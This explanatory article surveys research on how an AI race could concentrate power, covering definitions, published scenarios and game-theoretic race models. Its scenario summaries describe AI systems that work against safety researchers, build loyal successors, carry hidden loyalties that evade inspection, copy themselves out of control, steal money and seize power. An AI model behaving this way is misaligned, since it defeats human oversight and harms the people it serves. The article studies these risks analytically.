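# How a winner-take-all contest over AI could lead to authoritarian rule, inequality and loss of human autonomy

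## The scenario and the ideas behind it

Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that a contest to build the most capable systems could end in authoritarian rule, even if the systems do exactly what their owners intend. In this scenario, several companies and states race to build AI that can replace most skilled human work, each believing that the winner will take nearly everything. One or a few pull ahead and use their lead to gain economic, military or political power. Because their AI does the work that soldiers, officials and employees once did, they no longer need the cooperation of large numbers of people, and courts, elections and rival firms can no longer restrain them. A small group then makes the important decisions, most other people have little influence and perhaps little income, and nobody can reverse the situation.

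### The causal chain

The scenario starts with a winner-take-all contest, in which the first to succeed gains most of the benefit and rivals cannot catch up, or believe they cannot. A company or government that expects to lose everything by coming second will hurry, whether or not the expectation is right. For AI, the expectation rests largely on the idea of an intelligence explosion, very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the subject from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that the first developer to automate its research could pull rapidly ahead. Competitors might follow with intelligence explosions of their own, so the lead would last only if they had started far enough behind or if the leader's first gain was very large.

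*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes how a group that is ahead in AI might suddenly become dominant by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Clarke and Whittlestone compare this to the Spanish conquest in the Americas, which they attribute at least partly to technological and strategic advantages. Dominance could also come gradually, without any confrontation. As AI takes over more work, people find it harder to sell their labour, income flows to the owners of AI and other capital, and a fairly small class of owners comes to steer the future.

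A government or company that dominates its rivals still faces checks at home, and these depend heavily on its need for other people. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Soldiers can refuse an order, officials can stall, and engineers can resign or talk to a journalist. An AI workforce would do none of this unless somebody had built it to. Rose Hadshar, the researcher who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that these checks evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that a group with a vast, fast AI workforce might bypass them. She thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup, while elections continue but matter less and less.

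The profile describes three routes from weakened checks to rule by a few. A group could use AI to seize control of existing institutions, most dramatically in an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. It could become rich enough to buy or bypass those institutions. Or it could interfere with what people know, so that most of them cannot tell what is happening or organise against it. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most. Any one route might be enough, but combinations look more dangerous, because wealth buys political influence, which in turn protects that wealth, and a public that cannot follow events would struggle to resist either.

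In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define the extreme case by three conditions that must all hold: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. For each condition, Stead and Hobbs list alternative mechanisms. For example, a developer might gain its advantage gradually, in a sudden intelligence explosion, or instantly by hacking or seizing someone else's systems.

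Blocking a single mechanism may achieve little, because another can replace it, but blocking any one of the three conditions is enough to prevent the extreme outcome. The probability of that outcome is the chance that a group acquires the power, times the chance that it then disempowers the majority, times the chance that the result then becomes permanent. This product is smaller than any of its factors, but it need not be tiny, because a group that has already acquired great power will probably find the other two steps easier.

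Extreme power concentration, in which a very small group makes the important decisions about the future without effective checks, could come about without a decisive lead in AI or a race. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with the 80,000 Hours profile, treats automation as the main cause and a lead as something that strengthens its effect. On this view, if AI replaces labour, power moves towards the owners of capital even when several rivals are evenly matched. A single government could also centralise control of AI without a race, for reasons of its own such as fear of terrorism. A race adds haste and an excuse for leaving out safeguards. A coup in one country would not be enough to produce extreme power concentration. Even the most powerful government does not make all the important decisions today, so the leaders of a successful coup might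 still be far from having that much control.

Some forces also work against this concentration of power. 80,000 Hours mentions that an intelligence explosion might stall and let those behind catch up, that the number of leading companies might grow, and that commercial competition might give ordinary consumers access to strong AI. AI could also make direct democracy more practical by helping to combine people's preferences.

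### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Neither marks a sharp threshold in the concentration of power. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* instead uses an economic marker, the stage at which capital can substitute for labour, and predicts that power will concentrate gradually as capabilities increase.

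Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue the aims its developers or operators intend. Clarke and Whittlestone explain that this is hard because developers train a system by adjusting its internal parameters until it scores well on some measure, and many different aims would produce the same good score. Researchers call this difficulty the alignment problem. Suppose developers train a law enforcement system to reduce reported crime. At first crime would probably fall, but a more capable system could later lower the figure further by suppressing complaints and hiding police failures. Solving the alignment problem would not determine who controls the system, and a perfectly aligned system would work as well for an operator who wants to rule a country as for one who wants to run a hospital.

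In comparative politics, "authoritarian" describes a regime that does not hold periodic free and fair elections, which leaves out elected governments and companies. In *What authoritarianism is … and is not*, the political scientist Marlies Glasius (2018) proposed a definition based on conduct instead. Glasius defines an authoritarian practice as a pattern of actions, in an organised setting, that sabotages accountability to people over whom a political actor exerts control, by cutting off their access to information, disabling their voice, or both. Accountability here is a relationship in which those with power must explain their conduct, others can question and judge it, and consequences may follow.

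By this definition, authoritarian practices also occur in democracies. Hungary's 2010 media law let a government-controlled body impose prohibitively high fines on broadcasters, which discouraged criticism without formal censorship. Glasius's *We Should Worry About Authoritarian Practices, Not Just Populist Leaders* gives an American example, the National Security Agency's mass collection of communications data. Officials kept the programme secret, and when the Director of National Intelligence was asked at a congressional hearing in 2013 whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans, he answered "No, sir, not wittingly." The definition can also extend to business, and Glasius's later book, *Authoritarian Practices in a Global Age*, includes a chapter on corporate and public-private practices in mining.

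Glasius distinguishes sabotaging accountability from merely lacking it, so the concept of authoritarian practices does not cover every kind of unchecked power. A lack of accountability may result from weak capacity or from the way institutions work. An AI company that openly outgrew every regulator would therefore hold unaccountable power without yet engaging in an authoritarian practice. It would be engaging in one if it systematically hid what its systems were doing or silenced people who tried to find out. This is one reason to treat authoritarian rule and extreme power concentration as separate outcomes, even though each makes the other easier.

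Autonomy is the ability of a person or a people to form their own aims and act on them without manipulation or domination. Personal autonomy is the freedom to run one's own life, and collective autonomy is self-government. Glasius and Marcus Michaelsen (2018), in *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere*, make a corresponding distinction between illiberal practices, which infringe the autonomy and dignity of the person, and authoritarian practices, which threaten democratic processes. Censorship does both, but one can occur without the other, as in the Philippines, where President Rodrigo Duterte openly endorsed the killing of drug users and had considerable public support for it. With advanced AI, one can imagine the reverse, where people have good medicine and wide private freedom but no part in deciding how their society runs.

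Inequality can likewise be of wealth or of political power, which are distinct even though one can often be converted into the other. The sociologist Michael Mann separates four sources of power (ideological, economic, military and political), and the LessWrong post illustrates their independence with a powerful FBI official who may find it hard to become either rich or famous. People living on generous payments from AI profits could be comfortable but have no leverage over whoever makes the payments. The world is already very unequal in both wealth and political power. 80,000 Hours notes that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and that almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Extreme power concentration would go far beyond this. Today, no company earns as much as 1 percent of world output, and more than two billion people live in electoral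 democracies.

### Rule through AI and rule by AI

A better-known fear is that AI will escape human control and take power for itself. Tom Davidson, a researcher quoted in the LessWrong post, shows that this scenario closely resembles a human takeover. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI, which then seizes power, either for itself because it is misaligned or for a small group that controls it. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* similarly distinguishes catastrophes caused mainly by human decisions about the use of AI from those in which the AI clearly acts against its operators' decisions.

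A race to develop AI could help either AI systems or human rulers gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists malicious use, the AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AI as four separate sources of danger, but also connects them. Perfectly controlled AI is probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled AI, and a company under competitive pressure may deploy the imperfect kind because it is useful and rivals have something similar. Some of those systems might then seek power. Under the same pressure, a government that fears a rival may rush AI into its armed forces before anyone has checked whom the systems obey. They might answer to one official instead of the law, or have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition deliberately built in to serve one person or group.

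Some remedies, such as better tests for hidden behaviour, would help against both a rogue system and a would-be ruler, but others would not. Reliable obedience protects people against a rogue system, but a would-be ruler also needs it from an army of machines. For this reason, the LessWrong post, which assumes that developers have more or less solved alignment to their operators' wishes, recommends models that follow the law over models that follow only their operator.

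### From the singleton to the disputes of 2026

Bostrom (2005) named this end point in *What is a Singleton?*, defining a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not be a tyranny. A democratic world republic would count, and so would a moral code that everybody followed and enforced.

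Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, thought that life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He thought a good one could stop arms races and, if people created it early enough, prevent the extreme inequality that might follow when one state, elite or individual gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence. But nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. Today, when a single state goes wrong, other states can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers. Bostrom also thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make a bad singleton stable forever.

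The economist Bryan Caplan took up the political side. He wrote on Econlib (2005) that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had asked him for a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, and that his would explore the emergence of a stable totalitarian world order. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) added totalitarianism to a list of risks that were otherwise mostly things like asteroids and pandemics, and a central concern was how long such regimes could last. Caplan was not especially alarmed, and wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause. He still thought small risks were worth studying, because at $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion.

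Hendrycks and colleagues described a similar outcome in 2023, but caused by a safety measure rather than the race. They worried that governments, alarmed at what terrorists could do with AI, would impose intense surveillance and restrict the technology to a trusted minority. This overcorrection could lead to a totalitarian regime and, in extreme cases, an "entrenched dystopian civilization", because AI would let a small group watch and control a population without enlisting millions of officials. Similarly, Bostrom's singleton could end dangerous competition but be catastrophic in the wrong hands.

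For a long time, mainly philosophers and a few specialists discussed these ideas. In 2025 researchers began to work out specific mechanisms in detail, including AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces their participation. By early 2026 the supply of AI hardware was visibly concentrated in a few companies. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI.

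Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US government then quarreled openly over who sets the limits on how the military uses those models. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot". One can see it as a government pushing aside a limit on its own power, or as a private company claiming a decision that belongs to elected officials.

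The same question arises within the industry over access to the strongest models. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to centralising access in the name of safety because it lets a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier and what research is allowed. Wider access, though, would also make dangerous capabilities available to more people who might misuse them.

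## What published scenarios describe

Several groups of researchers have written stories that describe, date by date, how an AI race could lead to concentrated power. The stories include invented companies, committees and votes. Some follow a single path closely, while others come in sets that explore how much possible futures could differ. Most appeared in 2025 or 2026, and readers can already compare the opening chapters with what happened.

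### Project Fortress

The 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration includes a short scenario with fictional companies and institutions. The profile describes the scenario as very stylised and only one of many ways things could go. In it, checks on power stop working one after another, without anyone staging a coup.

The story starts in 2029, when a US company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. An intelligence explosion follows, but competitors, including some in China, begin their own within months, so Apex does not get far ahead. Fearing that China will soon use its industrial base to overtake the United States, the US government creates Project Fortress, which puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of government officials and laboratory executives. Competition between American companies no longer acts as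 a check, and neither does public scrutiny, because the council operates in secret. Apex uses its early lead to secure three of the nine seats. It also provides the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers, so the council relies on Apex for much of its information about the company.

By 2032 unemployment is rising and AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The government no longer needs a productive workforce to fund itself, so ordinary people lose the leverage that need gave them. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the most important decisions about military AI, infrastructure and the redistribution of income. Only people with direct connections to the council or the big AI companies can use the most advanced tools.

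The president then proposes blocking a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power used to train and run American AI. The council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal is quietly dropped. All the council's AI systems run on Apex's architecture and subtly favour Apex, but technical inspection doesn't reveal this because the traces are too faint for less advanced models to detect. Public opinion doesn't act as a check either. Most people want to beat China, and when they ask their personal AI advisers, which are usually weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models, about the merger, they get persuasive arguments that it serves the national interest.

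By 2035 the American economy has tripled, which is about 20 percent growth a year if counted from 2029. Other countries have stagnated and can no longer restrain the project from outside. Inside the council, AI systems controlled by the Apex and Paradox executives draft most proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information reaches the other members. News analysis and government briefings pass through the same systems, so the press also fails as a check on the executives. The executives could seize the council openly but do not need to.

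The hidden bias is the hardest part of the story to believe, because a secret loyalty would have to survive for years in every important system without an engineer leaking it or a rival's model finding it. Congress and the courts do not appear, although a merger of that size would normally involve both. The order of events is more convincing. The first checks fail because the government, afraid of a rival, chooses to consolidate the industry while Apex is only months ahead.

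### A race with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a much longer story that describes month by month how a race might go. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They aimed to predict accurately, whereas 80,000 Hours only wanted an illustration.

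AI 2027 assumes that a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by three to nine months and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. The main Chinese company, DeepCent, has much less computing power. In February 2027 China steals an OpenBrain model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. By August the White House has a contingency plan to seize the datacentres of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. Chinese overtures about arms control produce no agreement.

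The turning point comes that autumn, when safety researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. Unlike in Project Fortress, several checks work at first. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and Congress issues subpoenas. The administration also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

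Agent-4 then builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 gains influence mainly by giving excellent advice, trading favours and lobbying. By late 2029 most people either go through the motions of their old jobs or live on a luxurious basic income, and in 2030 the AI that has replaced Agent-5 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Until then, most people live much as they do in Project Fortress, in material comfort but under political institutions that somebody else has captured. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. If so, a small group of people with obedient AI could use the same methods.

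The "slowdown" ending starts from the same decision, but this time it goes the other way. The team wrote this ending second, as the most likely route from that point to a future in which humans remain in control. But the humans with authority over OpenBrain's systems at that point are the committee's ten voting members, who decide a matter that affects everyone. Some of them answer to an elected president and others to a company. If the committee keeps its authority and later systems are reliable, a handful of people will command a superintelligence that does what they want. Solving alignment would therefore not remove the danger in Project Fortress, as it would the danger in the race ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that power remains concentrated in this branch, and they do not recommend it as a plan, though they think slowing down is the better choice.

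### Centralised and dispersed futures

Aviv Ovadya, who works on democratic ways of governing AI, described two paths to dystopia in a November 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a project that asked how AI would change life by 2040. In the first, autocratic centralisation, powerful corporations and authoritarian countries unilaterally control extraordinarily powerful AI. In the second, ungovernable decentralisation, everyone has unrestricted access to it and people cause massive, irreversible harm, deliberately or by accident. A measure against one of these dangers can increase the other, as in the dispute over access to the strongest models. Ovadya put the chance that society would take one of these paths above 95 percent unless it made a very large effort to avoid them. The essay recommends a third path of heavy investment in democratic institutions, including representative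 deliberations and decision processes that work across borders.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes eight futures that differ in how many actors develop AGI and in who gains from it. The researchers reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

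In the four decentralised futures, several actors develop AGI at about the same time. A coalition of democracies might keep the lead and deny rivals the chips they need. The United States and China might reach rough parity in a second cold war. AGI might be so cheap that companies, criminals and political radicals all have it and governments lose power to them. Or a serious accident might lead to a treaty that both great powers quietly evade.

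In the centralised futures, one actor leads. In "The New '90s", the US government takes direct control of AI development while foreign competitors fall more than a year behind. China leads in "Authoritarian Advantage", and the AI systems themselves take over in "The AGI Coup". In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China risks war, perhaps over Taiwan, because it fears the American lead will become irreversible.

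"Authoritarian Advantage" covers repression in the most detail. In it, automated surveillance lets rulers identify dissidents with near-perfect accuracy, and loyal machines replace low-skilled workers. A truthful and loyal AI adviser could also ease what political scientists call the dictator's dilemma, in which subordinates tell a ruler only what he wants to hear. The scenario depends on AI favouring central control, and Pavel and colleagues point out that many Western intellectuals in the Cold War wrongly feared that Soviet planning had a similar advantage.

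RAND's categories are based on the power of countries, so they do not distinguish a good outcome for the American state from a good outcome for Americans. In "The New '90s", the government controls the most advanced AGI and decides who can use it. The scenario ends well because it assumes that officials find ways to govern AGI properly and that AGI does not undermine the state's legitimacy. Without those assumptions, it would closely resemble "Project Fortress".

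The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* uses two main variables, the pace of AI progress and whether one dominant actor controls development. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advanced AI* that the team combined expert consultation with morphological analysis, which lists the possible values of each uncertain factor and looks for combinations that fit together. This produced five scenarios with two endings each.

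Two of the five scenarios describe a race between states, but neither leads to a dictatorship run by people. In "Arms race", the United States secretly pools the work of three leading laboratories, and only 200 trusted people know. China forms its own consortium and later proposes a pause on military AI, which the United States refuses because neither side could verify it. The scenario ends either in a war over Taiwan run by largely automated command systems, or in a nuclear standoff and three blocs that distrust one another. In "Take-off", governments back national champions and postpone safety work. By 2030 human leaders mostly approve what AI recommends, because it is nearly always right. In the happier ending, people are healthy and rich, but many withdraw from civic life because they can no longer shape or understand the future. In the other, misaligned AI systems take control and confine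 the surviving humans to comfortable zones they may not leave.

"Big AI" is the Centre's clearest case of human power without accountability, and it does not require superintelligence. Five American companies dominate with AI agents that still need human oversight, and Washington restricts open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. The scenario has two endings, and in both the companies' political power depends on whether their customers can go elsewhere. In "Silicon blackmail", the companies reportedly divide the world market among themselves, and those still in Europe hint that they will leave, to pressure it into weakening its regulation. The European Commission refuses, the companies begin pausing their services, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital systems running. In the other ending, a European company trains a competitive model, and Europe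 gets by when one American company carries out its threat to leave.

The remaining two scenarios imagine that countries cooperate or that progress stalls. In "Diplomacy", an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control and steals about $140,000, which frightens governments into working together. In one ending, a treaty makes licensed companies pay a 25 percent tax, which the member countries share. Growth reaches 7 percent a year, although many people worry about the power of the few licensed companies. In the other ending, the United States loosens a joint pause on deployment by starting a limited pilot of AI research agents, and China copies it within days. Both governments publicly call the pilots confidence-building, while their generals treat them as a race for a scientific edge. In "Plateau", AI progress stalls. In one ending, cheap local models spread widely and do mostly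 good. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards of an open model, and hackers use the uncensored versions that circulate afterward. This second ending is a mild form of Ovadya's ungovernable decentralisation.

The British government's set pays more attention to work and income. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced a set from 2023. For the 2023 set, officials chose five uncertain factors with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new edition has six factors: capability, model distribution and access, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation.

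Progress slows in two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", but AI is more widely adopted and does much more harm in "Open Frontier". In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI matches most humans at most intellectual tasks, but income is distributed very differently. People remain involved in most work and many new roles appear in "Augmented Growth", while in "Transformation Economy" AI displaces workers and the profits largely go overseas. In "Take-Off", the economy grows substantially, many people lose their jobs and competitors neglect safety as they race each other. Political freedom is not one of the six factors in the scenarios, so they cover inequality more than authoritarian rule. The Office does expect a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, with much of the gain going to them, their investors and the owners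 of key inputs.

### Where the scenarios agree and differ

| Scenario | What drives it | Who ends up with power | Most people's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Fortress, 80,000 Hours | Fear of China, consolidation | Executives of two companies | Little influence, no unbiased news |
| Race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues | Fear of China, misaligned AI | An AI system | Comfort, then death |
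| Slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues | A decision to slow down | Humans, at first a joint committee | Depends on those in control |
| Authoritarian Advantage, Pavel and colleagues | AI that suits central control | Authoritarian governments, led by China | Surveillance and selective repression |
| Silicon blackmail, Centre for Future Generations | Costly computing, limits on open models | Five American companies | Uneven gains, job losses, few alternatives |
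| Cognitive revolution, Centre for Future Generations | A race and self-improving AI | AI systems that consult people | Abundance, little say in politics |
| Transformation Economy, Government Office for Science | Automation of most tasks | Profits go largely to foreign firms | Widespread job losses |

In most of these scenarios, most people do not become destitute. They lose influence more often than income, and that influence usually goes to whoever supplies the advice and the infrastructure. In both Project Fortress and *AI 2027*, a small group of officials and executives has to decide whether to restrain the leading company's AI, and fear of China helps defeat the attempt. The scenarios differ on whether a race produces a single winner. In "Arms race", it leads to a war or a stalemate.

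These scenarios are closer to one school of thought than to independent forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their authors know one another's work. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for their input, along with Jeff Alstott of RAND and Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours. Pavel and colleagues cite *AI 2027* and also thank Alstott. The race ending of *AI 2027* and the Centre's "Loss of control" also share an unusual plot detail, in which rival misaligned AI systems negotiate and build a common successor that combines their goals.

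### What a scenario can show

Anyone who writes a scenario has to say what happens next and who lets it happen. This can reveal that a supposed danger could not plausibly come about, or that a safeguard depends on one person's vote. Project Fortress shows how power could become extremely concentrated without an illegal seizure, and *AI 2027* presents one decision as able to change the outcome. Policymakers can also test a plan against several scenarios. For example, a rule that keeps open models available helps in "Big AI" but might do harm in "Plateau", where criminals misuse one.

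A scenario does not establish how likely its outcome is. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has a chance of about 11 percent. The broad outcome can still be much more likely than any single story about it, because other routes may lead to it. Counting how many scenarios end badly does not help either, because Pavel and colleagues deliberately chose futures with a large impact over probable ones, and the British office gives no likelihoods and leaves out any response by the UK government. How strange a scenario seems is also a poor guide to its likelihood. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

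Predictions with dates can be checked later. In an earlier scenario, written in August 2021, Kokotajlo got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. That record is a reason to take his technical forecasts seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about how a president or a committee would behave. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also consider their account of the years after 2026 much less well grounded.

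*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes role-playing exercises at RAND in which participants advised the US government during an invented AI crisis. Those who believed that the first mover would gain an advantage favoured responses that would bypass normal government processes. People may act differently when the stakes are real, but this is consistent with the step in Project Fortress at which fear of a rival overrides ordinary procedure. The exercises also suggest a risk of such stories, since a reader convinced that second place means ruin may want to skip the same procedures.

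### Assumptions that events have overtaken

AI progress could still stall, but it has not done so on the schedule in "Plateau", in which investors lose enthusiasm in late 2025 and AI agents still lose track of long tasks in 2026. The largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. The Office also cites measurements by the evaluation organisation METR of the software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

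The same figures imply that task length doubled roughly every three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues had cited a doubling time of four months from 2024 onward, so progress on this measure has been faster than the trend they started from. In July 2025 they nevertheless pushed back by a year and a half their median forecast for AI that outperforms the best human programmers. That November they said that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their medians had been somewhat later. They have published newer forecasts since.

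"Big AI" assumes that Chinese companies will be more than a year behind by early 2027 and that an American company leads in open-weight models. The British office instead says China has led in open-weight models since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January 2025. China's lead makes it harder for a few American companies to leave their customers without an alternative, although it does not mean that China leads in AI overall.

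In Project Fortress, "The New '90s" and *AI 2027*, the US government and the country's leading AI companies become close partners. The public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 shows that this partnership can break down. A government could still compel the companies to consolidate AI development, but they might resist instead of taking seats on its council.

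## Why competitors race and accept more risk

In most of these scenarios, a rival is only months behind, so someone presses on with a system they have reason to distrust. Even careful, well-informed people can make this choice. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows how competitors who understand a danger can each find it rational to accept more risk than any of them wants.

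### A model of skimping on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and later researchers still start from this model. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Cutting corners on safety can easily win the race when μ is small, but it gains a team little when μ is large, because differences in capability then mostly decide the winner.

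A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Because the n teams are all in the same position, they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

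Suppose one team now lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and letting another team win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

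s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The model has two further versions, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
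| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When teams know nothing, halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams but only lowers it from 80 to 60 percent for five. Enmity and the number of teams affect the risk only through their product, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same risk as two with an enmity of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more knowledge of the teams' capabilities increases the risk. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. If it leads by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, because with any more safety the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to win. If two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third. At full enmity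 (e = 1), the winner's average safety is therefore also one third, and the risk of disaster is 67 percent.

Adding more teams can reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and about 1 percent for five.

The model accounts for politics through enmity, e. A government that expects its rival to use AI to impose a dictatorship will put e close to 1, and this fear alone leads it to take fewer precautions. If both sides feel this way and know nothing about capabilities, each has a 25 percent chance of success, and there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. Each side therefore faces a 75 percent chance of either a disaster or a rival victory it considers equally bad, compared with 50 percent if both took full precautions. Armstrong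 and colleagues left out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, but such attitudes may exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that some people might risk everyone's death rather than lose.

In this model, a disaster means an accident, not tyranny, so a dictatorship could still arise when the risk of disaster is 0 percent. The distinction matters because Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Fewer teams would usually mean fewer accidents, but also fewer independent holders of power who could restrain the winner.

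There is some evidence that AI companies trade safety for speed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives opposing views of the race. Miles Brundage, who thinks it invites disaster, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state that they may relax their safeguards if others do. He adds that companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. He grants that better testing processes explain part of the change. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. These examples don't prove that competition was the cause, but they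 are what one would expect if competition led companies to accept more risk.

### Racing at a loss

The teams in the 2013 model cannot trade off money or staff, and they do not consider whether the race is worth winning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

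They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that size, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving it. Wioletta Dziuda explained why firms race despite the negative expected value in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe just as much as one that stays in, so it may as well stay and hope to win.

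This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while building it. In its leaked prospectus for a stock market listing, as Basu describes it, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and told investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It could also explain why such leaders ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets a firm slow down without falling behind. But a firm might ask for the same rule because it expects to comply more cheaply than smaller rivals, and the model provides no way to distinguish these motives.

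The critical size also affects policy on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can reduce the risk, because firms spend part of the increase on safety. Rationing chips in such a market could therefore do harm.

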